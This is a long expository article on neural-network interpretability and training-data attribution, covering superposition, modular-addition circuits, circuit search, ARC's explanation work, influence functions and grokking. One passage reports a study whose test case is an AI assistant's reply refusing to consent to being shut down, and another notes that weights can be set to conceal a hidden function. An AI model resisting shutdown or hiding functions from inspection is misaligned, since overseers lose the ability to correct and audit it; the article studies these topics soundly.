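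Olah concludes from this that if every activation stood for one understandable feature, each weight would link two features, and people could study the weights one at a time. But researchers don't agree on what a feature is. Defining it as a property of the input that people can describe leaves out anything the network uses that people have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent parts into which a layer's activations can be divided, but admits that this is vague.

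Even when we know the units at both ends of a weight, its effect isn't fixed, because a ReLU unit that is off doesn't respond to small changes in its inputs.

### Different weights, same behaviour

The units in a hidden layer have no natural order. If two of them are swapped along with their weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, or about 10^1,166, and each gives a different list of weights.

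The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so we can multiply a unit's bias and incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output. With c = 2,

> 3 × ReLU(0.5x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 1.5 × ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 2).

For the inputs 2 and 1, both sides give 3. The weight on x₁ has doubled from 0.5 to 1, but we learn nothing about the network from this change. The weight's sign and its ratio to the unit's other incoming weights stay the same, as does the product of the weights along a path, which is 0.5 × 3 = 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 for x₁.

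These symmetries make it pointless to compare two networks weight by weight without first matching their units. They are less of an obstacle to understanding a single network. A compiler could also arrange 512 variables in memory in 512! ways, or store every length in centimetres instead of metres, but a reverse engineer has to understand only the version in front of them.

### More features than units

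Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features, are harder to analyse. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in 2022 with small networks trained to compress several features into fewer hidden units and then recover them. When the features were active often, the networks stored only as many features as they had hidden units and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had hidden units by representing them as overlapping directions.

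Three features fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Value in unit 1 | Value in unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.866 |

To read a feature back, the network multiplies the two activations by that feature's values and adds the results. If only A is active, the readout is 1 for A, 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.866 = −0.5 for B, and also −0.5 for C. A ReLU turns the two negative readouts into zero, so the network recovers A exactly. If A and B are both active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are active, they cancel and every readout is 0.

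These errors matter little if the features are rarely active. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active at once on only 0.7% of inputs. The overlaps can also be much smaller in larger layers. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√512 = 0.044, so a layer of that size can hold far more than 512 nearly separate features.

But neither unit in the example stands for one feature. The activation of unit 1 is A − 0.5B − 0.5C, and any weight leading out of it multiplies this whole mixture. If a later unit takes input from unit 1, we can't tell from the weight between them alone whether the later unit uses B or receives B only as a side effect of reading A.

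Olah compares the way a network assigns features to units to the layout of a computer's memory. A byte usually holds one value instead of eight unrelated bits, partly because processors handle whole bytes efficiently. Similarly, applying ReLU to each unit separately makes a network more likely to give each feature its own unit, though networks often don't. A program that ignored byte boundaries would also be much harder to reverse-engineer.

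### A network that adds by rotation

Researchers have read most of an algorithm from the weights of at least one small transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition, in which a sum starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Their transformer, which had one layer with 512 hidden units, received two numbers from 0 to 112 and scored each of the 113 possible answers. After long training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it got nearly all of the others right.

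The network treats each number as an angle:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into positions on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and likewise for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. It multiplies these values to find the position of the sum, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. It gives each answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

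The network does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores 1.40.

For most hidden units, the combined weights from the unit to the 113 answers follow a single wave, so the weight to answer 40 is roughly the wave's value at 40. The wave's frequency, amplitude and phase therefore approximately describe all 113 weights, which look arbitrary individually.

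Nanda and colleagues tested this account. A formula using only the five frequencies reproduced the whole 113 × 512 table of these combined weights with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. The cosine or sine of the two inputs' sum explained 93% to 98% of the variance in particular weighted sums of the hidden units. The formula for the final scores explained 95% of their variance, and substituting it for the network's own scores reduced the error on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. With the five frequencies removed, the network did no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

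The last two results are the most persuasive, because they show that the network can do the task without what the explanation leaves out. However, the task was unusually favourable, because the researchers knew exactly what the inputs and outputs meant, and the right mathematical tools for analysing repeating patterns already existed.

### The same task with a different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, which couldn't multiply the positions of the two numbers. It also placed numbers on circles but used a new method, the Pizza.

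The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 1 lies on a line through the centre, 15 degrees clockwise from the top. The midpoints of 10 and 3 and of 6 and 7 lie on the same line, the latter on the other side of the centre. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify the line nearest to the midpoint. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that combining the positions this way is linear, while the Clock needs products. The later steps of the Pizza need absolute values, which a ReLU network can compute easily because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

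The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, although the sums are 6 and 8 modulo 12. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

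Gradients helped tell the methods apart. Since the Pizza uses only the sum of the two positions, a small change to either has the same effect on a score. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number's position depends on the other number. The similarity between the gradients for the two positions was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the scores, but the Clock formula explained about 75%. A wrong account of an algorithm can therefore fit most of what a network does. Looking at the first layer wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because both networks use that layer to place numbers on circles.

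As Zhong and colleagues changed the number of units or the strength of attention, networks between these two switched sharply from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and others didn't use circles at all.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. If they are 1 and 2, the number is 7. In a Pizza network with modulus 59, units with frequency 15 narrow the answer down to numbers about 3.93 (59/15) apart, or roughly every fourth number. Other frequencies give other spacings, and only the correct answer fits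 them all.

Olah and colleagues claim that different networks form similar features and circuits. Here that holds for the features, which are circles, but it holds for the circuits only in this abstract form. Predicting which sums a network gets wrong requires the detailed version, because only the Pizza is prone to errors on opposite numbers.

### Searching for circuits

Nanda and colleagues found their algorithm by inspection, which is impractical for large networks. An automatic search could look for the smallest set of units that produces the same answers without the rest of the network. A group of 512 units has 2^512 possible subsets, or about 10^154.

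Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in 2024 that many versions of this problem are NP-hard or harder. Several remain hard even if the circuit only has to be approximately right. As with verification, these are worst-case results, so the problem could be easier for the networks people train.

They also identified easier goals, such as finding a working circuit with at least one indispensable unit. To find one for a given input, one can put the units in any order and remove them from the front. The network gives the right answer with all 512 units. Suppose it doesn't with none. Then at some point removing one more unit must break it, and repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in nine tests. The circuit left just before that point works, but it may contain hundreds of units that it doesn't need.

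This problem is harder for programs. A program slice is a set of statements sufficient to reproduce the value of a chosen variable, and Mark Weiser showed around 1980 that no algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program. For a feedforward network with a finite set of inputs, one can in principle find the smallest circuit by trying them all.

There may also be more than one right answer. Consider a network whose inputs are 0 or 1 and whose output should exceed 0.5 only when the inputs differ:

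> output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is 2 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. If we delete either the first two units or the last two, the output is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so the answer is still always right. The first pair computes "one input but not the other", in both directions, and the second pair computes "at least one, but not both". Each pair is a complete circuit for the task, and the two share no units.

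Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in trained networks. One tiny network that had learned this function contained 85 different circuits that each computed it without error, and most of these could be interpreted as logic gates in many ways. Further experiments can rule out some candidates. In the network above, switching off single units and measuring the size of the output shows that both pairs contribute. But finding a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour doesn't prove that the network relies on that circuit alone. A designer can also set a network's weights to conceal a function, so a search that finds nothing suspicious doesn't prove that nothing is hidden.

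### Making weights easier to read

One response is to divide up the weights instead of the activations. Parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for components that add up to the original weights, with as few and as simple components as possible at work on any one input. The weights that store three features in two units have an obvious decomposition:

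| Weights | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into unit 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Into unit 2 | 0 | 0.866 | −0.866 |

Each column is one component. On an input with only A, only the first column is needed, and the other two could be zero without changing the output. The method searches for such components without any prior information about A, B and C. The early tests used toy networks like this one. In a network that stored five features in two dimensions, the method recovered one component for each feature.

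Another option is to train a network that is easier to read. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all of their weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. At that rate, two layers of 512 units would have about 262 connections between them instead of 262,144. At equal accuracy, the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers. The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of text had 12 parts and 9 connections. However, these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and reading them doesn't explain the models people already use.

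Anthropic's attribution graphs, also from 2025, do apply to a deployed language model. Researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from millions of rarely active features, and traced how these features influenced each other on a particular prompt. For the prompt "36+59=", one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, a small case of modular addition. The researchers got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. However, each graph shows connections in the substitute rather than in the original model, and covers only one prompt.

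### Complete explanations of very small networks

Researchers can also test how large a network can be before they fail to explain it completely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, did this in 2026 with a collection of trained networks that have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that its researchers more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters but have failed to fully explain one with 432.

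These networks are recurrent and must find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest of them has ten weights and reads two numbers, x₁ and then x₂. Using the freedom to rescale ReLU units, ARC first turned it into an equivalent network with input weights of 1 and −1. The remaining weights were close to a pattern in which the two hidden units end up as

> ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

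For the numbers 3 and 5 these are 2 and 0, and the network correctly picks the first position. A hand-built network with exactly these units never makes a mistake. In the trained network, the weighting of the two numbers is off by about 1 part in 2,000 in some regions. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate.

The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Two of its units, 2 and 4, together keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative). At each step, their values are approximately

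> new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)
> new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4),

where x is the number just read. For the sequence 3, 7, 5 this gives:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Once we know this, the two weights of −1 that lead into unit 4 are easy to explain. Together they subtract the previous maximum, so unit 4 is positive only when the new number exceeds it.

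ARC interpreted three more units similarly. Each tracks the maximum of a slightly different set of numbers. Most of the other eleven have many connections and no clear description. ARC used the idea to build a different network by hand, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. It still can't calculate from the trained weights why the original network is right 95.3% of the time.

ARC has a demanding test for a full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. The test adds up, in bits, how surprising each fact that an explanation has to check is. A property that a random network would have one time in four counts as two bits. The explanation of the ten-weight network totals about 40 bits, mostly from two near-equalities between coefficients, each accurate to 1 part in 2^11. An explanation is complete if its total, including any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy, is no higher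 than the number of bits of selection that training applied. ARC thinks the ten-weight network plausibly passes. The same region-by-region check would fail for a deep network, because the number of regions, and with it the number of bits, grows exponentially with depth.

### An algorithm in place of a reader

ARC doesn't expect people to read large networks. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes that an explanation could be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to humans, provided an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average behaviour.

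The main application is estimating the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a network causes a disaster only if three independent events happen together, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding one such case by random testing takes about 10^18 runs. If we know the events are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the results.

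Such an estimate has to follow from the network's structure. Suppose an algorithm runs a network on 100 of its 2^n possible n-bit inputs and gets the output 1 every time. A statistician would estimate an average output of about 1. ARC's kind of algorithm would return 100/2^n if its explanation otherwise suggests an average of 0, because that explanation gives no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100.

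ARC conjectures that, given a suitable short explanation, such an algorithm can always do at least as well as random sampling. To match 10,000 random runs, for instance, it must take no longer than about the time of those runs and have a squared error of at most 1/10,000 of the output's variance. Because an explanation could simply contain the right answer, ARC requires the same explanation to work for a question chosen at random from a large family of questions about the network. ARC also hopes that a second algorithm could build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as training itself.

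A standard formula gives the average activation of a single unit. If the inputs of the unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 1 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its weighted sum is also normal, with mean 1 and variance 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The formula then gives an average activation of 1.113. We would have to run the unit about 890,000 times to estimate this average by sampling with a typical error of 0.001.

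In deeper layers the activations no longer follow a normal distribution, so *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks statistics called cumulants. The first two kinds are averages and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. The algorithm updates the cumulants layer by layer and ignores those above a chosen order. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this as alternating between an exact step and a simplification that stops the amount of information from growing exponentially.

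On feedforward ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It did so across computing budgets that ranged over a factor of up to ten million, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for fixed-depth networks with polynomial activation functions, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width if the permitted error is small enough.

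All of these networks had random weights, so they had no learned structure to explain. In its announcement, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction and expects the next step, which has to deal with training, to be much harder. ARC would consider even matching random sampling on the trained network with 432 parameters a major breakthrough.

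In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director argues that neural networks differ from other computations only in how complicated they are. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising regularity they have found, and he thinks a network's behaviour very probably has an explanation too. At present, researchers can count how many maths problems GPT-5.6 solves but can't predict the number from its weights. He gives a less than 50% chance that finding explanations will be about as easy as training the networks, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time.

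The history of mathematics is weak evidence for that second hope, because mathematicians choose which problems to work on and tend to publish the ones they solve. Under ARC's approach, an algorithm that correctly estimates the chance of a catastrophe would count as an answer. That may be all an engineer needs, but nobody would learn from it what any particular weight encodes.

### Are large human-written programs any clearer?

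If networks are just complicated computations, perhaps large ordinary programs are no easier to understand. Some alignment researchers have argued this about logical and probabilistic models, which have a reputation for clarity. Take one line from a program that sets insurance premiums:

> risk = 3 × smoker + 0.1 × age

The line seems clear, but the computer would produce the same results from

> v3 = 3 × v1 + 0.1 × v2,

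which is as obscure as a unit with weights 3 and 0.1. On this view, the hard part of understanding any model is to work out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world. Logic doesn't solve that problem. A programmer does, by choosing names. If an automatic procedure built a probabilistic model of the whole world from data, it would have billions of nameless variables and be about as opaque as a neural network.

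Names can also mislead, because nothing forces a variable to contain what its name suggests. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program supplied figures in pound-force seconds and the navigation team treated them as newton-seconds.

Critics of this argument reply that it compares the wrong things, because a model with five variables is clearer than a network with 5,000 weights that does the same job, even if the variables are unnamed. They also point to large programs that people understand in practice, such as game engines and the software that renders animated films. People decided in advance what each part of these programs would do, so a programmer can study one part and mostly ignore the others.

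Modules help by reducing the number of possible interactions. Two fully connected layers of 512 units have 262,144 weights between them. If the units in each layer divide into 16 equal groups, and each group affects only its counterpart in the next layer, only 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 weights remain, and each set of 1,024 can be studied separately. Olah thinks meaningful variables matter even more than modules. He would find it difficult to understand a program written as one giant function, but he would be terrified of one whose memory didn't divide into variables.

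Programmers use comments to explain what a line is for and why they rejected an alternative, which the code itself usually doesn't show. Comments can be out of date, but a reader can check them against the code. Websites often use a tool to remove comments and shorten names before sending code to browsers. The code runs exactly as before, and a patient reader can usually still work out what it does, because it is still mostly divided into the same functions.

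The critics are right that today's large programs are easier to understand than neural networks, and the original argument is right that this is because people wrote them to be read, whatever the notation. If an automatic search produced a program of the same size and judged it only by its output, there would be little reason to expect it to be clearer than a neural network.

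## Why training arrived at these weights

Someone who asks why a network has a certain weight may want to know which updates moved the weight from its starting value to its final one, which training data it depends on, or why training in general finds solutions of this kind and not others that fit the data equally well. Engineers can often recover the updates exactly, but the updates explain very little.

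### Replaying a training run

Training is a program, and running it again with the same inputs gives the same weights. The inputs are the starting values, the examples in their original order, the step size at each update and any other random choices. A training log supplies most of these inputs (Deng, Hu and colleagues, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, 2026). Some developers also publish the order of the data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the released data stream of the Pythia language models to estimate how much each example lowered the loss on a set of test texts.

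The arithmetic has to match too, because later updates can enlarge even a tiny difference in rounding. These differences can be avoided, at least for small networks. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) report in *MathaMAGICal* a bit-identical rerun of the 30,518 training steps of a language model with 86 million parameters.

If each of those steps changes every weight, a replay shows about 2.6 trillion changes, and the reason for every one is that the gradient pointed that way.

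A program's commit history, the record of successive changes to its code, is much shorter than a training log, and programmers often state the purpose of a change in it. For example, a programmer might write "round prices up, because the tax office rejects fractions of a cent", and a later reader then knows what the line is for and when they can delete it. Some messages are useless or wrong, but a training log has no messages explaining individual weights. Developers could write down purposes only for their own decisions about the data, the loss and the architecture.

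### The same data, different weights

Suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w^x for a whole number x. Its only training example is x = 2, with the correct answer 1, so the squared error is

> (w² − 1)², with slope 4w(w² − 1).

At w = 0.1 the slope is −0.396, so gradient descent raises w, and with small steps it ends at 1. At w = −0.1 the slope is 0.396, and w falls until it reaches −1. The loss is zero in both cases. But for x = 3 one model outputs 1 and the other −1, and this difference comes entirely from the starting value of w, not from the training data.

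The order of the training examples can also affect the final weights. For example, a model might estimate a single number by moving its estimate halfway towards each example it sees. Starting from 0, the examples 1 and 3 move the estimate to 0.5 and then 1.75. In the opposite order, they move it to 1.5 and then 1.25.

Earlier training affects real networks in a similar way. Lee and colleagues trained one 86-million-parameter network on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of training that included arithmetic. The code-trained network solved 130 of 200 new problems, and the other solved 26.

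### Estimating the effect of one example

We can find out exactly how a network depends on one training example by training it again without that example. Doing this for every image in a set of 50,000 would take 50,000 training runs. An influence function instead estimates the result from derivatives of the loss at the end of a single run.

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the gradient is zero. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one training example, and let H be the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope of the average loss changes as each weight changes. If we increase the example's share of the average by a small amount ε, the gradient is no longer zero but εg. The weights must then move by some δ that brings it back to zero. Moving them by δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, so

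> Hδ + εg = 0, and therefore δ = −εH⁻¹g.

Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the weights move by about H⁻¹g/n. To estimate how this changes the loss on a test example, we multiply by the gradient of that loss:

> change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹g.

If the result is positive, removing the example would increase the test loss, so the example was helpful. The factor H⁻¹ accounts for the other examples, since the weights move further in directions that those examples hardly constrain.

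In a simple case, the model is one number θ, trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss ½(θ − x)² for each value x. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

The estimate is too small because it is calculated as if four examples still constrained the model, when only three remain. For a mean, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 1,000 values it would be off by only 0.1%. Predicting a test loss adds a second error. The loss for a test value of 2 is ½(4 − 2)² = 2, and the formula predicts a change of 2 × (−1.5) = −3, which would make the loss negative. The loss actually falls by 2, to zero.

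Statisticians had used influence functions for decades before *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning. The main obstacle was the size of the Hessian, which would have 6.3 billion entries for the digit classifier with 79,400 weights. Koh and Liang showed how to approximate the product H⁻¹g without writing out H.

One test of the estimates used logistic regression, which is similar to a network without hidden layers, to recognise digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. The method also found harmful examples that a comparison of pixels would miss. For instance, one training image of a 7 made a model that told 1s from 7s less likely to recognise another 7.

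### What the estimates measure in deep networks

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one minimum, so retraining always leads to the same weights, but a deep network has many minima. If the model w^x has reached 1, we can't tell from its slopes there that a new run from another starting value would end at −1.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence-function estimates with the results of retraining for five digit classifiers. The rank correlations were between −0.08 and 0.12, which is no better than guessing. They removed only 20 training examples per network, one at a time, so the test would have detected a strong relationship but not a weak one.

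They then identified what the estimates do approximate. Suppose we adjust the trained network to raise its loss on one example, while penalising any change to its other predictions and any large movement of its weights. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the result of this adjustment. Roughly, the estimates predict how the network would change if we made it forget the example with as little disruption as possible.

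Bae and colleagues argue that their substitute for retraining is often more useful than retraining itself. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change in a retrained network comes only from training for longer. The substitute works well for finding mislabelled examples, but it leaves out any effect an example had earlier in training, including on which minimum the network reached.

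Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with it, and one was about Anglican bishops. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind the ship's computer, Hal. Another influential text was about a man close to death in a desert.

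This suggests that larger models generalise from the meaning of a text and not only from its words. But Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the substitute target from 2022, not against retraining, so we don't know whether a model trained without the story about Hal would have replied differently. They also expect the method to miss important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

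In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to establish which sentences a model had learned particular things from. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern, such as the reflexive in "the boy hurt himself", from the model's training data and trained a second model on the rest. They then selected test sentences that only the first model got right. An influence function applied to the first model should then pick out the removed sentences. They did the same with facts, such as the capital of Poland.

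The sentences with high scores were relevant on average, but some did not contain the pattern or fact in question. The scores may still be right, because models can learn from indirect evidence. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald showed in 2024 that a language model can learn the unusual construction in "a beautiful five days" from related phrases, even if its training data contain no examples of that construction.

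### Differentiating through the whole run

If we start the model w^x from random values, about half of the runs give 1 for x = 3 and the others give −1. The best prediction of the average is 0, which is wrong for every individual model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore keep the starting values and the order of the data fixed, and ask instead how one particular run would have ended without some of the examples.

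One method multiplies the loss on each training example by a number, 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is absent. It treats the entire training run as one long calculation and uses backpropagation to find the slope of the final test loss with respect to each number. This is possible because each update is a smooth function of the weights and the data.

The model that moves halfway towards each example shows how this works. If a and b are the multipliers for the examples 1 and 3, the two updates are

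> θ₁ = 0.5a
> θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.5b(3 − θ₁).

With a = b = 1, the result is 1.75, and its slopes are 0.25 for a and 1.25 for b. The slopes therefore predict 1.5 if we remove the first example and 0.5 if we remove the second, and both predictions are exactly right. If we remove both examples, the slopes predict 0.25, but the model stays at 0. The predictions for real networks also become less accurate as we remove more data.

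Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the resulting losses with the losses they had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, but that test covered only fine-tuning, a short extra phase of training on a smaller set of examples.

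The method needs a separate backward pass through training for each prediction we want to explain, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute by combining many predictions in one backward pass. With 100 passes for 500 predictions, the correlation was 0.45 for an image classifier and 0.55 for a small language model, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for the full method.

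Deng and colleagues studied a method that also follows the path of training but needs less computation and relies on further approximations. They found that earlier versions assumed plain gradient descent, although most networks are now trained with AdamW, which rescales each step according to previous gradients. Correcting this roughly doubled the correlation for GPT-2. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps still to come.

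Lee and colleagues tried to cover a language model's training from its random starting values, which none of these results does. They trained small models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The table compares the results, though the tests removed different amounts of data. Deng and colleagues, for instance, left one example out of a single update.

| Study | Network | Part of training covered | Rank correlation with retraining |
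|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | Five digit classifiers | None, only the final weights | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9 image classifier | Whole run | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9 image classifier | Whole run | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model, 92 million parameters | Fine-tuning | 0.995 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 | Further training on Wikipedia text | 0.73 to 0.84 |
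| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B | Fine-tuning | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 86 million parameters | Whole run | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, 152 million parameters | 100 steps, at four different stages | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The calculation over the whole run failed because the slopes grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with every step it went back. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.45% per step multiplies a number by about 10^59, and the common 32-bit format can't hold numbers above about 3 × 10^38. Limiting the size of the slopes prevented the overflow, but the resulting predictions were not significantly better than guessing. The growth also shows that a tiny change early in training can have an enormous effect later.

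Even accurate scores of a training example's importance apply only to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations below 0.09.

The importance of whole categories of data did carry over between runs. The test problems required the model to add and then multiply, an order it had never seen in training. When all worked examples were removed from a later stage of training, the model solved none of the 200 problems. It solved 148 when the same amount of random data was removed instead, and 126 when simple facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" were removed. However, the worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

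### From memorising to a rule

A network can change from one kind of solution to another during training. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small transformers trained on modular addition first memorise the training sums and get almost all others wrong. Long after the training loss has become tiny, they quite suddenly start getting new sums right. The researchers called this grokking.

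Nanda and colleagues, who worked out how their transformer adds by rotation, also followed its weights through training. The model had memorised its training examples after about 1,400 rounds. Over the next 8,000 rounds the rotation algorithm gradually formed, although the answers to new sums hardly improved. The memorised answers then faded over several thousand more rounds, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

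Removing frequencies from the network's output revealed the hidden part of this process. When only the algorithm's five frequencies were left, performance on new sums began to improve well before the full network's accuracy did. When those five were removed, performance on the training sums got worse as training continued, which showed that the network was coming to depend on them. The sudden jump in accuracy was therefore the last stage of a gradual change.

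Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, helps to explain why the network switched from memorised answers to the algorithm. Both fit the training data, but the memorised answers need larger weights in total, so weight decay pushes the network towards the algorithm. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks in these experiments did not switch.

That is a reason for training to arrive at the algorithm, but not at its particular frequencies. Other seeds lead to other frequencies, and nothing in the full addition table makes one frequency better than another. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number in the table by a suitable constant, modulo 113, turns any frequency into any other while only reordering the table. The choice of frequencies must therefore come from the random starting weights or from the random selection of sums used for training.

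### Which solutions gradient descent prefers

For some simple models, we can prove which of many perfect solutions training will find. Take a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and the correct answer 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. Each update changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so w₂ always moves twice as far as w₁. Training therefore ends at (1, 2) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (5, 0) if it starts from (4, −2).

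In each case training finds the perfect solution closest to the starting point, as it does for all linear models with squared error. This is the kind of general reason we wanted, and it also lets us predict the model's outputs on other inputs. For the inputs 1 and 0, the first model gives 1 and the second gives 5.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers in 2018. If a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual loss gradually turns the classifier's boundary towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

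Depen Morwani and colleagues extended the idea to modular addition in 2023. They studied networks with one hidden layer that squares its weighted sums instead of applying ReLU. They proved that, among such networks with weights of a fixed total size, those that separate the right answer most clearly from the wrong ones use waves, as the trained transformer does. However, the theorem describes the best possible network, which uses every frequency. The transformer, which has a different architecture, used only five.

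No result of this kind predicts what a large language model will learn. Even for modular addition, Zhong and colleagues only found out which networks use the Clock algorithm and which use the Pizza algorithm by training them.

### Is the recipe easier to understand?

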